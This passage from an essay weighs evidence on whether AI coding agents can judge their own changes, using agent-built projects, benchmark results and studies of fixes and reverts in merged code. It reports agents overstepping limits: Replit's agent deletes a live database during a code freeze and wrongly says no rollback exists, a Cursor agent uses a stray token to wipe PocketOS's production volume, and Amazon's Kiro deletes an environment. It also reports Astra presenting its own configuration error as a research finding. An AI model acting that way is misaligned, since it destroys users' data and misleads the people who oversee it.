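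The blogger at jmason.ie doubts that the level of spending is viable and worries about how much bad code will result, particularly in a security product. The worry is reasonable, because many working patches in Endor Labs' ranking had security holes. Scenarios about honest users won't reveal such holes, so StrongDM also needs scenarios about attackers. Willison, the most independent witness, saw a demonstration, which is a poor way to find security holes.

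*Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?*, a critique from Stanford Law School, says that no human reviewed the code, wrote the test or built the replica, which makes it hard to trace responsibility when something goes wrong. StrongDM says that humans define what the system should do, the scenarios it must handle and the constraints that matter. Both could be true if people decide what the scenarios should cover and agents write them. People would then still supply the requirement, but never see the code meant to meet it.

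### A million lines from Codex

OpenAI built a product for its own staff in a similar way. Lopopolo (2026), in *Harness engineering*, reports that the team started from scratch in late August 2025 and had Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, write everything, including the tests and documentation. Five months later there were about a million lines, and three engineers, later seven, had overseen roughly 1,500 merged pull requests. Lopopolo estimates that writing the code by hand would have taken ten times as long. Hundreds of OpenAI employees have used the product, which ZenML's *Zero Human-Written Code* identifies as a data analysis agent.

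Nobody read all the code because it grew so quickly. A million lines over 1,500 pull requests is about 670 lines per request, and Lopopolo gives an average of 3.5 pull requests per engineer per day. Each engineer would have had to review more than 2,300 lines a day, not counting lines that later changes replaced.

Progress was slow at first because Codex lacked the tools and structure it needed. When it failed at something, the engineers asked what was missing and had Codex build it. They made it possible to start a separate copy of the product for each patch, so that Codex could operate the copy through a web browser and search its logs. Codex can now reproduce a reported bug, record a video of it, fix it and record another video to show that the bug is gone. It can also check whether it has met an instruction such as "make sure the service starts in under 800 milliseconds".

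The engineers also moved what they knew into the project's files, since an agent can't see a decision made in a Slack conversation. They first tried a single, very large instruction file, but it left less room for the task and soon went out of date. They replaced it with a file of about 100 lines that works like a table of contents. They also limited which parts of the program could depend on which others, and had Codex write automatic checks to enforce these limits. When a patch breaks one of them, the error message includes instructions for fixing it.

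OpenAI is in effect trying to write down what Peter Naur called the theory of a program. Naur thought documents could never convey it, but OpenAI's automatic checks do more than documents, because an agent can't overlook them as group B overlooked the compiler's design notes. It will take longer to find out whether the checks are enough, since Naur's compiler lost its structure over about ten years. Lopopolo says OpenAI doesn't know how well a design holds up over years when agents write everything.

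Agents gradually took over code review as well. Codex reviews its own patch, asks other agents to review it, responds to their comments and repeats this until all the reviewers approve. It often merges the patch itself. Lopopolo says people may review a patch but don't have to, while ZenML describes a rule against human code review. The agent is supposed to consult a person only when a decision needs human judgement.

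Agents may approve each other's mistakes. *Fable 5 reset the leaderboard. The blind spots didn't move*, a study by Toloka, which sells AI services, tested how agents apply business policies. When two models from different developers failed the same task, they made at least one identical error 71 percent of the time, against a baseline of 30 percent. But OpenAI's reviewers can also run the product, so they don't have to rely only on reading the code, which they might misread in the same way as the agent that wrote it.

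OpenAI merges patches with few mandatory checks, and when a test fails intermittently, the team often reruns it later instead of delaying the patch. Lopopolo admits that this would be irresponsible in a slower project, but says that here corrections take little effort and waiting wastes a lot of time. That may be fair for an internal tool, whose users can report a bug and wait an hour for a fix, but a shop that sends out the wrong refunds may not get the money back.

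Codex also copied whatever patterns were already in the code, including bad ones. For a while the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up. They then wrote down general rules, such as using one shared tool instead of writing several similar ones, and had agents check regularly for violations. A person can review most of the resulting patches in under a minute. The engineers still decide what counts as bad code, but only once for each kind of fault, and agents apply that decision throughout the code.

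A commentary on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, also called *Harness Engineering*, argues that a harness makes developers' experience explicit but "can only go so far", and should direct human attention to where it matters most. Lopopolo's account fits that description quite well. However, the account comes from the company that sells Codex, and Lopopolo says that the product sometimes breaks but not how often.

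### The newest models and less tidy work

Much stronger models have appeared since these projects began. The AI engineering publication Latent Space had access to GPT-6 Astra before its release in September 2026 and ran more than 20 billion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) through it. The testers built a dozen tools, four of which replaced software they had been paying for. They also built a single incomplete but working substitute for both GitHub and the website-hosting service Vercel. One Astra agent often managed 20 to 50 others.

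Latent Space concluded that Astra can do the work of a junior AI engineer for about $6 an hour. At 33 tokens a second and $50 per million tokens, an hour of output costs $5.94, though running many agents at once costs much more. The testers used most of these tools themselves, so they could see whether a tool did what they wanted.

The review *Astra is worth the fuss. We're still keeping Fable* was more critical. It found that Astra kept adding text and interface elements that the task didn't need, and that Claude Fable 5.1 did better on complicated apps. Tests of the requested features would miss these additions because the features still work. The AI writer Pawel Jozefiak had been most impressed by how rarely Fable 5's work needed fixing. *I Am an Anthropic Guy. GPT-6 Astra Made Me Resubscribe to Codex* (Jozefiak, 2026) rated Astra a level above it. These are the impressions of a few enthusiasts,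 but they concern work that somebody wanted done.

Epoch AI has tested models on its own work more systematically. In October it gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), and marked the results against the criteria it would use for an employee. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the criteria on average. Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if a person had submitted it. In November Hong tested the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which also fell short of the employee standard.

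The models in the October test did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that required judgement. In one task, Astra ran a pilot experiment on other language models and set their output limit too low, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. Astra then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing, when it should have checked its own setup. An ordinary test would have passed, because the code did exactly what Astra wrote it to do. Irwin's essay described this kind of failure a year before Astra was released.

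However, Epoch dropped one task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable basic chart on the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work.

Two wider tests also show low scores that are rising fast. The Remote Labor Index uses real freelance projects, including web apps, architecture and video, and people judge whether the agent's work is at least as good as a paid professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5 percent of projects when the test first appeared. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* puts Fable 5 at 15.8 percent, about twice the figure for Opus 4.8.

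GDPx is a deliberately difficult test of 206 tasks from 11 expert fields, including software engineering. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best score rose from 12 percent at the test's launch on 1 November to 19.3 percent later that month. GPT-6.2 Astra achieved the higher score and Fable 5.2 came second with 16.4 percent, although safety filters that block some tasks lowered both results. Kan and colleagues still describe GPT-6.2 Astra as bad at software engineering, so the model with the best overall score is not necessarily the best at programming.

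### Who supplied the oracle

The compiler alone shows that language models can keep improving a large program until it works. They could not have gotten 100,000 lines of code to build Linux by guessing whether to fix the code or the test. This doesn't mean they can do the same for any program, because each of the three projects had an unusually good way to tell whether the code was correct.

Carlini's agents had GCC and large collections of tests that other people had written. Any project that rebuilds an existing program has a similar advantage. *MirrorCode* (O'Connell, 2026) presents a benchmark in which agents rebuild whole programs without seeing the source code. The agents can learn what a program should do from how the original behaves. StrongDM and OpenAI were making new products, so they had to build their own scenarios, simulated services and checks.

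Human engineers need oracles too, and nobody would trust an untested compiler just because a person wrote it. But the argument against language models concludes that people must do the judging, and in these projects people did much of it. Carlini watched for Claude's mistakes and designed new tests to catch them. OpenAI's engineers turned users' complaints into criteria that a patch had to meet. They were judging whether the checks were good enough and no longer judged individual patches, which is what Alperen Keles meant by moving verification up a layer.

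Agents can do part of that work too. Codex wrote OpenAI's checks, and if Stanford Law School's description is right, agents built StrongDM's simulated services. So an agent can build an oracle once somebody has decided the project needs one. There is less evidence that agents can make that decision themselves. In one small case, Epoch's pilot experiment, nobody had prepared a check for empty answers, and Astra didn't think of a check that would have exposed its mistake.

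A good oracle doesn't guarantee success either. Cloudflare's agents had the original tests when they rebuilt Next.js, but the first release still had security problems. Agents can also struggle to improve a result that they can measure. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) tested whether agents could invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The agents could run experiments to measure whether an idea helped, and used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, but their best attempts achieved only 15 percent of the improvement from the human method.

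For the refund program, someone still has to discover the accounting system's rule, but an agent might be able to do it instead of a person. If it could search the logs of the shop's live system, as Codex can search the logs of its test copies, it might find an old refund that the accounting system had rejected and work out the $3.33 rule from it.

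## What happens to agents' changes after they are merged

Patch B fails only when a real refund reaches the accounting system. Failures like this appear once a change runs with live data, real users and other companies' services. A few agents have damaged running systems badly enough to make the news, but those agents were mostly running commands directly, not submitting patches for someone to merge. The incidents are therefore better evidence of how well agents understand their surroundings than of the quality of merged code, which has been studied separately.

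### A freeze that Replit's agent ignored

In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an app with an agent from Replit, a company that lets people make software by describing it. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted the app's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, meaning the agent should change nothing. SaaStr, the business community he founded, counts eleven warnings in capital letters.

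Some of the agent's database queries had returned nothing, and it later wrote that it had panicked. Such statements are weak evidence of why an agent acted, because a language model asked for an explanation will produce a plausible one whether or not it is true. The agent may have taken the empty results to mean there was no data to lose. But the preview version of the app, where the agent was working, used the same database as the live one. The agent's user, SaaStr, admits that it had never imagined the two were connected either.

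Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs", according to TechTarget. That may help explain why it then wrongly told Lemkin that nobody could roll the database back. Lemkin recovered the data anyway, and The Stack quotes a description of the rollback feature that explicitly includes database changes. But the agent didn't need documents to obey the freeze. The missing safeguard was separate databases for development and live use, an ordinary precaution that Replit then made automatic.

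### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations and payments. On 24 April 2026, an agent in the code editor Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes. It ran into a login problem and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's data. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used a single command to delete the volume, which held the live database. The deletion took nine seconds, according to the founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of their reservations.

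The agent explained that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, without reading Railway's documentation or checking whether the two environments shared the volume. This explanation deserves the same caution as the Replit agent's, but it fits the events well. The agent had also been instructed not to run destructive commands unless the user asked for them. The instruction mentions only commands for Git, the version-control tool, but its purpose obviously applies here too. The agent could have looked up whether the volume was shared, and even without knowing that, it could have avoided the damage by asking the user first.

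Crane had also made some wrong assumptions. The token was for managing web addresses, and Crane didn't know that it could also delete data. Crane complains that Railway offers no way to limit a token. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, replies that narrower tokens existed but that the site didn't make the choice obvious. Anyone who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but the agent used the API, which deleted the volume at once. Railway has since added the delay to the API.

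Crane also wrote in the post that PocketOS had lost three months of data. Leib (2026) reported in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that Railway later restored everything from separate backups, within 30 minutes of its chief executive speaking to Crane.

Abdelwahab thinks agents differ from people in two ways. Agents often misunderstand the difference between "production" and "staging", which people know even when the software treats the two alike. They also tend to carry on after noticing a mistake, when a person would stop and ask for help. Both claims are plausible, but Abdelwahab gives no figures, and a hosting company has an interest in blaming the agent.

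### What Amazon disputes

In December 2025 an outage affected a service that Amazon's cloud customers use to track their spending. The Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that it lasted 13 hours. Engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment", according to GeekWire's summary of that report. Amazon blamed user error, specifically a misconfigured role (a set of permissions), and said the same could have happened with any tool or by hand. It added that the outage affected one service in one of its 39 regions, and that no customers had asked about it.

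Both accounts could be true, since one describes what the agent did and the other explains why it could. Neither includes what information Kiro had about the environment, so nobody outside Amazon can tell what it misjudged. Deleting and rebuilding is a sensible way to repair an unused test environment, but not a service with customers. Amazon now requires a second person to approve access to live systems, which suggests that this was the missing safeguard.

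A second dispute followed in March 2026, after outages on Amazon's shopping site. *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) recounts a Financial Times report that an internal briefing had linked a "trend of incidents" partly to changes made with AI. Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, according to Amazon, an engineer followed wrong advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. If so, neither the tool nor the engineer checked whether the wiki was current.

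### Mistakes that people shared

Anthropic described a related problem in September 2026, after its models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found that the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

In most of these cases, people had made the same mistake as the agent. Lemkin thought the databases were separate, Crane thought the token was harmless, and whoever set up Anthropic's tests presumably thought they were isolated. Neither the people nor the agents had a complete model of their surroundings, but the agents did worse at acting sensibly without one. During the false alarm at Thule, NORAD's staff noticed evidence that didn't fit and held back. Anthropic's models had similar evidence and carried on, and the PocketOS agent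 took an irreversible step based on a guess it could have checked. Conrad Irwin's complaint that models don't notice missing context describes this fairly well.

But a handful of incidents can't show how often agents delete live data by mistake. Engineers sometimes do it too, and newspapers are less likely to report those cases. Comparing agents with engineers requires following many changes by each.

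### How often someone has to fix a merged patch

Several research teams have done this with AIDev, a public collection of pull requests from GitHub that identifies the work of five agents: OpenAI's Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, began with 6,774 merged agent pull requests and 5,044 merged human ones from popular projects, nearly all from the first seven months of 2025. For each one, they looked for a later pull request that met three conditions:

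1. The same project merged it within 30 days.
2. AIDev classified it as a fix.
3. It changed at least one of the same files, not counting files such as changelogs that almost every patch touches.

Many of these later patches were unrelated to the earlier one, so a language model, Claude Opus 4.8, read each pair and decided whether the later patch fixed a problem the earlier one had introduced. One of the researchers checked 60 of the pairs the model had accepted and agreed with its decision on 54. The agreement was the same for agents' patches and people's, so the model doesn't seem to have favoured either.

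The main comparison covers only 2,012 agent patches and 4,063 human ones, because the two sets had to come from the same months and have a full 30 days of history. Of these, 74 agent patches (3.68 percent) and 95 human patches (2.34 percent) needed a fix. The odds ratio compares fixed patches with unfixed ones in each group:

(74 / 1,938) / (95 / 3,968) ≈ 1.60.

Comparing agents with people within each project and then combining the results gives a ratio of 1.62 (95 percent confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39), so the true rate of fixes for agents' patches could be slightly higher than for people's or more than double. The estimated difference is about 13 extra fixes for every 1,000 merged patches.

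Agents opened 69.6 percent of the fixes to their own patches, and people opened 27.4 percent. Agents can evidently repair much of their own work, but they may not have noticed the faults themselves. The study records only who opened each fix, and a user may have found the problem and told the same agent to fix it.

The method also misses any fix that took longer than 30 days or changed different files. If the shop solved its refund problem by relaxing the accounting system's rule, nobody would edit the refund code again, and Patch B would count as a success.

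### Half as many reverts, or more fixes

A revert undoes an earlier change, usually because it caused trouble. For *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) took merged pull requests from the same collection and found the file each had changed most. Kraishan then searched the next 90 days of commits (saved sets of edits) to that file for messages describing a revert.

| Author of the patch | Followed by a revert (%) | Odds ratio against people (95% interval) |
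|---|---|---|
| People | 11.5 | – |
| OpenAI Codex | 6.1 | 0.50 (0.44 to 0.57) |
| Claude Code | 10.5 | 0.90 (0.60 to 1.36) |
| Cursor | 11.4 | 1.00 (0.79 to 1.25) |
| GitHub Copilot | 12.5 | 1.10 (0.93 to 1.31) |
| Devin | 14.5 | 1.31 (1.11 to 1.54) |

Only Codex and Devin differ clearly from people, and in opposite directions. Kraishan concludes that which agent wrote a patch matters more than whether an agent wrote it.

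The narrow intervals make these results look more certain than they are. A revert counts against a patch if it touches the same file, even if it undoes someone else's change. This may partly explain why the rates are so high. By this measure, 11.5 percent of human patches were reverted, while Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that only 2.34 percent needed a fix, though over a shorter period. Busy files also collect more reverts, whoever edits them. The human patches come from 810 projects in which agents were also active, whereas the figures for agents appear to cover all 2,807 projects in the data. If people used Codex more in small, quiet projects, it would have fewer reverts even if its code were no better.

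The two studies also differ on which agent is worse. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that 5.5 percent of Codex's patches needed a fix, compared with 3.7 percent of Devin's. Kraishan found that Devin's patches were more than twice as likely as Codex's to precede a revert. Both results could be right, since one study measured fixes and the other reverts, but someone choosing between the two agents would pick Devin based on the first study and Codex based on the second.

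### One commit and 128 lines

In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (November 2026), Rahman, Begoug and Shihab examined how much such results depend on the way researchers measure. They studied survival, the time before somebody changes or deletes a line of code. Their data cover 854,139 lines from 2,802 merged pull requests in 215 projects, each followed for at least five months. They analysed the data in 88 ways that a reasonable researcher might have chosen.

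One commit shows why the choice of method matters. Somebody restyled 128 lines that Devin had written, to get a failing automatic check to pass, and began the commit message with "fix:". An analysis that treats every line as independent counts this one decision as 128 pieces of evidence that Devin's code doesn't last. An analysis that allows for lines in the same project changing together gives a much less certain result. A program that classifies commits by keywords also labels this one a bug fix because its message starts with "fix", but two of the three language models that read it classified it as tidying.

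Rahman and colleagues ran 22 analyses comparing Devin's code with human code across all projects, and another 22 comparing them only within the same project. For each set, the table shows in how many analyses Devin's code was changed sooner than human code, and in how many it was changed later.

| Projects compared | Treatment of lines | Sooner | No clear difference | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
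| All | Independent | 15 | 2 | 5 |
| All | Grouped by project | 3 | 18 | 1 |
| Same project only | Independent | 7 | 4 | 11 |
| Same project only | Grouped by project | 0 | 22 | 0 |

A researcher could honestly have reported any of the three verdicts. The second row has three "sooner" results, but the team got at least that many after shuffling the labels at random. In the last row, only 31 projects contained both Devin's code and people's. That is too few to detect a difference smaller than about threefold, so the row doesn't show that Devin's code is as good as people's.

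The result for the other four agents, mostly Copilot, is more consistent. With lines grouped by project, the agents' code lasted longer than human code in 24 of 44 analyses, showed no clear difference in 19, and was changed sooner in one. The typical hazard ratio within projects was 0.77, which means that at any time after the merge, people or agents were changing the agents' remaining lines at 77 percent of the rate for human lines. Code that lasts longer isn't necessarily better. It can last because it works, because nobody uses it, or because, as Naur feared, nobody understands it well enough to change it.

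The reason for a change is more informative than its timing. After correcting for classification errors, Rahman and colleagues estimate that bug fixes made up 24.0 percent of the changes to code from the mostly Copilot group, 24.4 percent for Devin's code and 23.6 percent for people's code. They also found that people made 87.7 percent of all later changes to agents' code. This can be consistent with the finding that agents make most of the fixes to their own patches, because the 87.7 percent covers all changes over several months, including new features and tidying.

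The team also tried to repeat the earlier studies on its own data. Kraishan had found that some agents' files needed fewer later commits than people's, but this difference disappeared once the analysis accounted for the project. The team didn't repeat the revert counts, and it couldn't test the figure of 1.62 directly because it had no verified fixes. It counted any change within 30 days instead and got an odds ratio of 0.86, which chance could explain. The excess of later fixes therefore still stands, but the evidence for it comes from one study with 169 fixed patches.

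### Easier tasks and patchy review

Nobody assigned the tasks to agents and people at random, and better statistics can't solve that problem. Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, found that people mainly give agents repetitive, well-structured work. They compared 2,275 merged agent pull requests with the same number of human ones from Python projects, and found that the agents' patches introduced bugs about as often as people's or less often. Most of the differences could be due to chance.

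An agent could look more reliable than a person just because its tasks are easier. Suppose that 2 percent of easy patches and 10 percent of hard ones go wrong, whoever writes them. If 80 of an agent's 100 patches are easy, 3.6 will go wrong on average. If 40 of a person's 100 are easy, 6.8 will. The agent appears almost twice as reliable, although the two do equally well on patches of the same difficulty. Comparing patches within one project doesn't remove this effect, since a maintainer may well keep the hard tasks and give the agent the rest.

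People also decide which patches to merge. In Mazloomzadeh and colleagues' data, projects merged 90 percent of Codex's pull requests but only 38 percent of Devin's, so a study of merged patches leaves out most of Devin's pull requests. Its results reflect the maintainers' choices as well as the agent's work. If maintainers had caught every bad patch, agents would look perfect after the merge even if most of their work was useless.

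*Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (Soualhi and Suleiman, 2026) examined patches that change both a program and the files that control how it is built, tested or installed on servers. Mistakes in these patches can easily go unnoticed until the program is running. Depending on the data set, between 43 and 56 percent of agents' patches of this kind were merged without a recorded review by anyone else, typically within about half an hour. Even when the contributor had no right to change the project directly, an agent's pull request had 64 percent lower odds of getting a human review than a person's. Some users may have read the agent's patch privately first, which would leave no record on GitHub.

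These effects would bias the figure of 1.62 in opposite directions. It understates how much worse agents would do on the same work if they were given easier tasks. But if people reviewed agents' patches less carefully, part of the excess is due to the weaker review, and human patches reviewed as lightly might have needed as many fixes.

### More often, or differently

On this evidence, agents' merged patches may fail in use somewhat more often than people's, but nobody has shown a large difference, and some comparisons find none. That is hard to reconcile with the strong claim that language models can't judge whether a change is sufficient, unless reviewers caught the insufficient changes, and agents' changes were often merged without review. The incidents suggest that agents fail differently from people, by acting quickly on an assumption about a live system when they could have checked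 or asked. No study has compared how often agents and engineers with the same access do this. Firms already needed the safeguards that were missing at Replit, PocketOS and Amazon for their human staff.

All the patches in these studies date from 2025 or slightly earlier, nearly all from before August 2025, so they predate the improvement in coding agents that Andrej Karpathy saw that December. Current models may make fewer mistakes, but users also give them harder tasks and more access, so the failure rate in practice could have risen or fallen.

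Studies of 30 or 90 days, or even a year, also can't find damage that takes years to appear, whether agents or people cause it. *Using AI agents in long-lived software projects*, a programmer's blog post, argues that serious software lasts for decades, and the damage to Naur's compiler took about ten years to become obvious. The post also says that Amazon's outages prove that AI can't supervise AI, which goes well beyond anything Amazon has confirmed.

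Finally, fixes, reverts and rewrites all depend on somebody noticing a problem. Customers have little reason to complain about Patch A's extra two cents, so unless someone at the shop checks the totals, the code could stay unchanged for years and count as a success in all of these studies.

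## How much of the work stays with people

Either a person or an agent could check the shop's totals. According to the argument against language models, it must be a person, because models lack something that judging requires. Firms' current practice can't settle whether a person is necessary, but it shows how much of the judging people still do and gives some clues about why.

### More code and a longer queue

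The largest study of this is *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, by two Harvard economists, Chen and Stratton (2026). Their data comes from Jellyfish, whose software helps firms track their engineers' work. The data combines GitHub activity with staff records, calendars, the use of three AI coding tools, and records from Jira, where teams list the bugs and features they are working on. The 14 November version covers 445 million work events from 720,542 engineers at 655 firms between January 2021 and August 2026, according to Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*.

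Firms adopted coding agents at different times, so Chen and Stratton could compare adopters with firms that hadn't adopted them yet, a method called staggered difference-in-differences. Suppose one firm adopts agents in March, and its output rises from 100,000 lines of code a month to 150,000 by June. Over the same months, output at a firm that won't adopt agents until September rises from 100,000 lines to 115,000. The estimated effect of agents is the first firm's increase minus the second's, which is 35,000 lines a month, or 35 percent of the starting output.

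The method works only if the two firms would have grown alike without the agents. If a firm bought agents because it was about to start a big project, the method would count the project's code as an effect of the agents. Chen and Stratton argue that the adoption date depends heavily on how long security checks, legal approval and small trials take, which probably has little to do with a firm's growth.

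In the November version, adopting agents raised the number of lines of code by 44 percent and pull requests by 35.7 percent. Resolved Jira issues, a measure of finished work, rose by only 13.7 percent, a result Chen and Stratton call borderline. The time between submitting a pull request and getting it approved rose by 56.1 percent, because patches waited longer for a reviewer and reviewers spent longer on them.

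In October many readers saw a bleaker summary in Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026). It quoted an Ars Technica report that found no significant rise in finished work at more than 700 firms. The Ars Technica report covered an earlier version of the same paper. It links to the same file, and its figures match those in the 4 August version.

| | August version | November version |
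|---|---|---|
| Firms | 718 | 655 |
| Work events | 300 million | 445 million |
| Data end in | March 2026 | August 2026 |
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Resolved issues | no significant change | +13.7%, borderline |
| Time in review | +49% (until merged) | +56.1% (until approved) |
| Comments per pull request | +35% | +38.6% |

In August, Chen and Stratton thought they could rule out a rise in finished work of more than 12 percent, but their November estimate is above that. The newer data includes five more months, when firms had better agents and more practice using them. It also covers a different number of firms, so progress may not explain the whole change. Either way, the headline "more code, but not more software" was probably already out of date when it appeared.

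Chen and Stratton's explanation is that agents produce more patches and that each patch gives reviewers more work. In the August version, the share of pull requests that reviewers sent back for changes nearly doubled. Suppose a team submits 100 patches a week, each patch takes an hour to review, and reviewers send back 20 of them, which each take another hour to review again. Review takes 120 hours. With agents, the team submits 135 patches and reviewers send back 40 percent, so review takes 189 hours. If the reviewers still have only 120 hours, they will finish about 86 patches a week, down from 100.

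Firms avoided this by moving people into review. Chen and Stratton estimate that labour spent on coding fell by 22.7 percent and labour spent on review rose by 43.4 percent. The August version found no significant effect on employment. It could rule out a fall of more than 2.9 percent in firms' total staff. For engineers, it could rule out only a fall of more than 13.8 percent, so a noticeable loss of engineering jobs remains possible.

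It's hard to hire more reviewers quickly, because 82.8 percent of reviews come from someone who already knows the code. This fits Peter Naur's view that newcomers learn a program by working on it with people who already understand it.

Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity* describes a separate study of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, which found a similar pattern. AI tools together raised coding activity by up to 180 percent, while developers started about 50 percent more projects and published only 30 percent more releases. The figure for releases leaves out the most independent agents, which can't release software themselves. These increases are much larger than those Chen and Stratton found, partly because they averaged over everyone at a firm, including engineers who rarely used the tools.

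Automatic checks seem to be less of an obstacle than they were. CircleCI, which sells a service for building and testing software, analysed more than 22 million automated runs from August 2026. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (2026), published in its newsletter Confident Commit, reports that builds have become faster and fail less often, but that most teams still aren't shipping any faster and unfinished work is piling up.

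### Approving code without fully understanding it

People who review more code don't necessarily review it well. LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, surveyed 377 engineers and leaders in the United States and Europe about code review. Kerner (2026) reports in VentureBeat that 45 percent of respondents called review capacity the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, and 47 percent said their organisations rely on agents to review code that those same agents wrote. The survey's sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells AI code review and benefits if human reviewers seem overwhelmed.

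In the same survey, 82 percent said that developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it, so the second figure doesn't mean that nearly half of these organisations have dropped human review. A person can read a patch after an agent has reviewed it. Chen and Stratton's data fits this, since about four in five firms had adopted AI review tools, but agents wrote only 23.3 percent of review comments in the August version.

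The survey's results about people are the hardest to reconcile with the argument. Only 26 percent of respondents were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. When asked about their reviews, 58 percent said they understood what a change was for but not every detail, and 11 percent said they mostly checked that it ran and passed the tests. A reviewer of Patch B would need enough context to judge what else the change might affect, but only 18 percent of respondents said reviewers regularly had that much context.

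These are opinions, and people may be too modest about their own reviews or too hard on their colleagues'. Still, the argument assumes that people have the understanding that models lack, and many reviewers aren't sure they have it.

Human reviewers may still be catching a lot. Chen and Stratton found no significant change in bug reports per developer after firms adopted agents, even though much more code was coming in. Woodruff had expected reviewers to start approving everything, and took this as evidence that they were reading more carefully. He also points out that a bug report is very different from an outage, and that firms that pay to analyse their engineers' work may be unusually disciplined.

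### Measuring how much time agents save

An agent saves its user time only if checking its work takes less time than doing the work. In early 2025, METR ran the best-known trial of whether AI saves developers time. Sixteen experienced open-source developers worked on 246 real tasks, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, yet the developers believed it had made them about 20 percent faster.

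That result is now mainly of historical interest. In a February 2026 update, METR reported on a later trial that included some of the same developers. The returning developers took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI (confidence interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more). New recruits took an estimated 4 percent less time (15 percent less to 9 percent more).

Both intervals include zero effect, but METR thinks the trial missed much of the benefit. Developers kept some tasks out of the trial because they expected AI to speed those tasks up. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take an hour by hand, and AI halves the time for four of them and makes no difference to the rest. The true saving is 20 percent. If the developer keeps three of those four tasks out of the trial, the measured saving is only 7 percent. Many developers also had agents working on several tasks at once,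 so the time spent on each task was no longer very informative.

In METR's May 2026 survey, respondents' median estimates were that AI made them three times faster and increased the value of their work by 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they remembered how wrong the developers in the first trial had been. A few days earlier, METR had reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and said that the company's survey on model use was little evidence of the overall level of risk, partly because earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get reliable answers to such surveys.

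Faster coding hasn't removed the need for checking, even at Anthropic. According to the technical publisher O'Reilly, Fiona Fung, an engineering director for Claude Code, said in June that verification, code review and security now slowed the team down, while writing code and tests rarely did any more.

### Two shops with the same queue

The fact that firms still have people review code, and that changes still queue for review, doesn't prove that models can't do it.

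When a person must approve every patch, the length of the review queue depends on how many patches arrive, how much work they need and how many people may approve them, not on whether agents could do the reviewing. Suppose two online shops have this rule, and one shop's agents would review patches perfectly while the other's would do it badly. If both shops start using agents to write code and get 35 percent more patches, the same queue forms at both.

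Firms can have other reasons to keep the rule. They may not have tested how well agents review, a customer's contract may require human approval, or managers may want a particular person to be responsible. Firms adopted some of these rules in response to failures. One of the 21 people Chen and Stratton interviewed described outages that followed AI-generated commits. The firm then required senior engineers to approve such code.

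The rise in rejected patches is better evidence about ability. Reviewers sent back nearly twice the share of pull requests, which suggests that more of the patches weren't ready, in many cases presumably because an engineer had trusted an agent's work. But reviewers may also look harder at code they know an agent wrote, and maintainers in METR's merging study sent back many human patches too.

A short review queue doesn't show that an AI reviewer judges patches well either, because a reviewer that approved everything would clear the queue even faster. When Jellyfish turned on an AI reviewer for 18 of its own engineers, the number of pull requests they completed more than doubled. A Place for Mom, a service that helps families find care for older relatives, has agents review patches in ten stages. It merged 2,822 of 3,478 pull requests in ten months, according to AAIF, an industry foundation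 for AI agents. Neither figure shows how many of the merged patches were good.

A firm could test whether agents can replace human reviewers by randomly assigning patches to human or agent review and counting how many merged patches fail. It would also have to count the good patches that each kind of reviewer rejected. The studies of self-verification come closer to such a test than any data on queues, and they found that agents can judge many patches but still make serious mistakes.

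### Four kinds of human work

People do at least four different jobs when they work with coding agents, and they keep each job for different reasons.

| Job | In the refund case | Main reason people do it | Effect of better models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saying what is wanted | The customer should get back exactly $10.00 | The choice belongs to the shop | They guess more of it correctly |
| Supplying facts | The accounting system accepts only $3.33 per item | The agent lacks access | They notice more often that a fact is missing |
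| Judging the result | A refund of $10.02 is too much | Limited ability, and the cost of mistakes | They take over much of it |
| Answering for it | Someone must repay money lost through wrong refunds | Accountability | They make it necessary less often |

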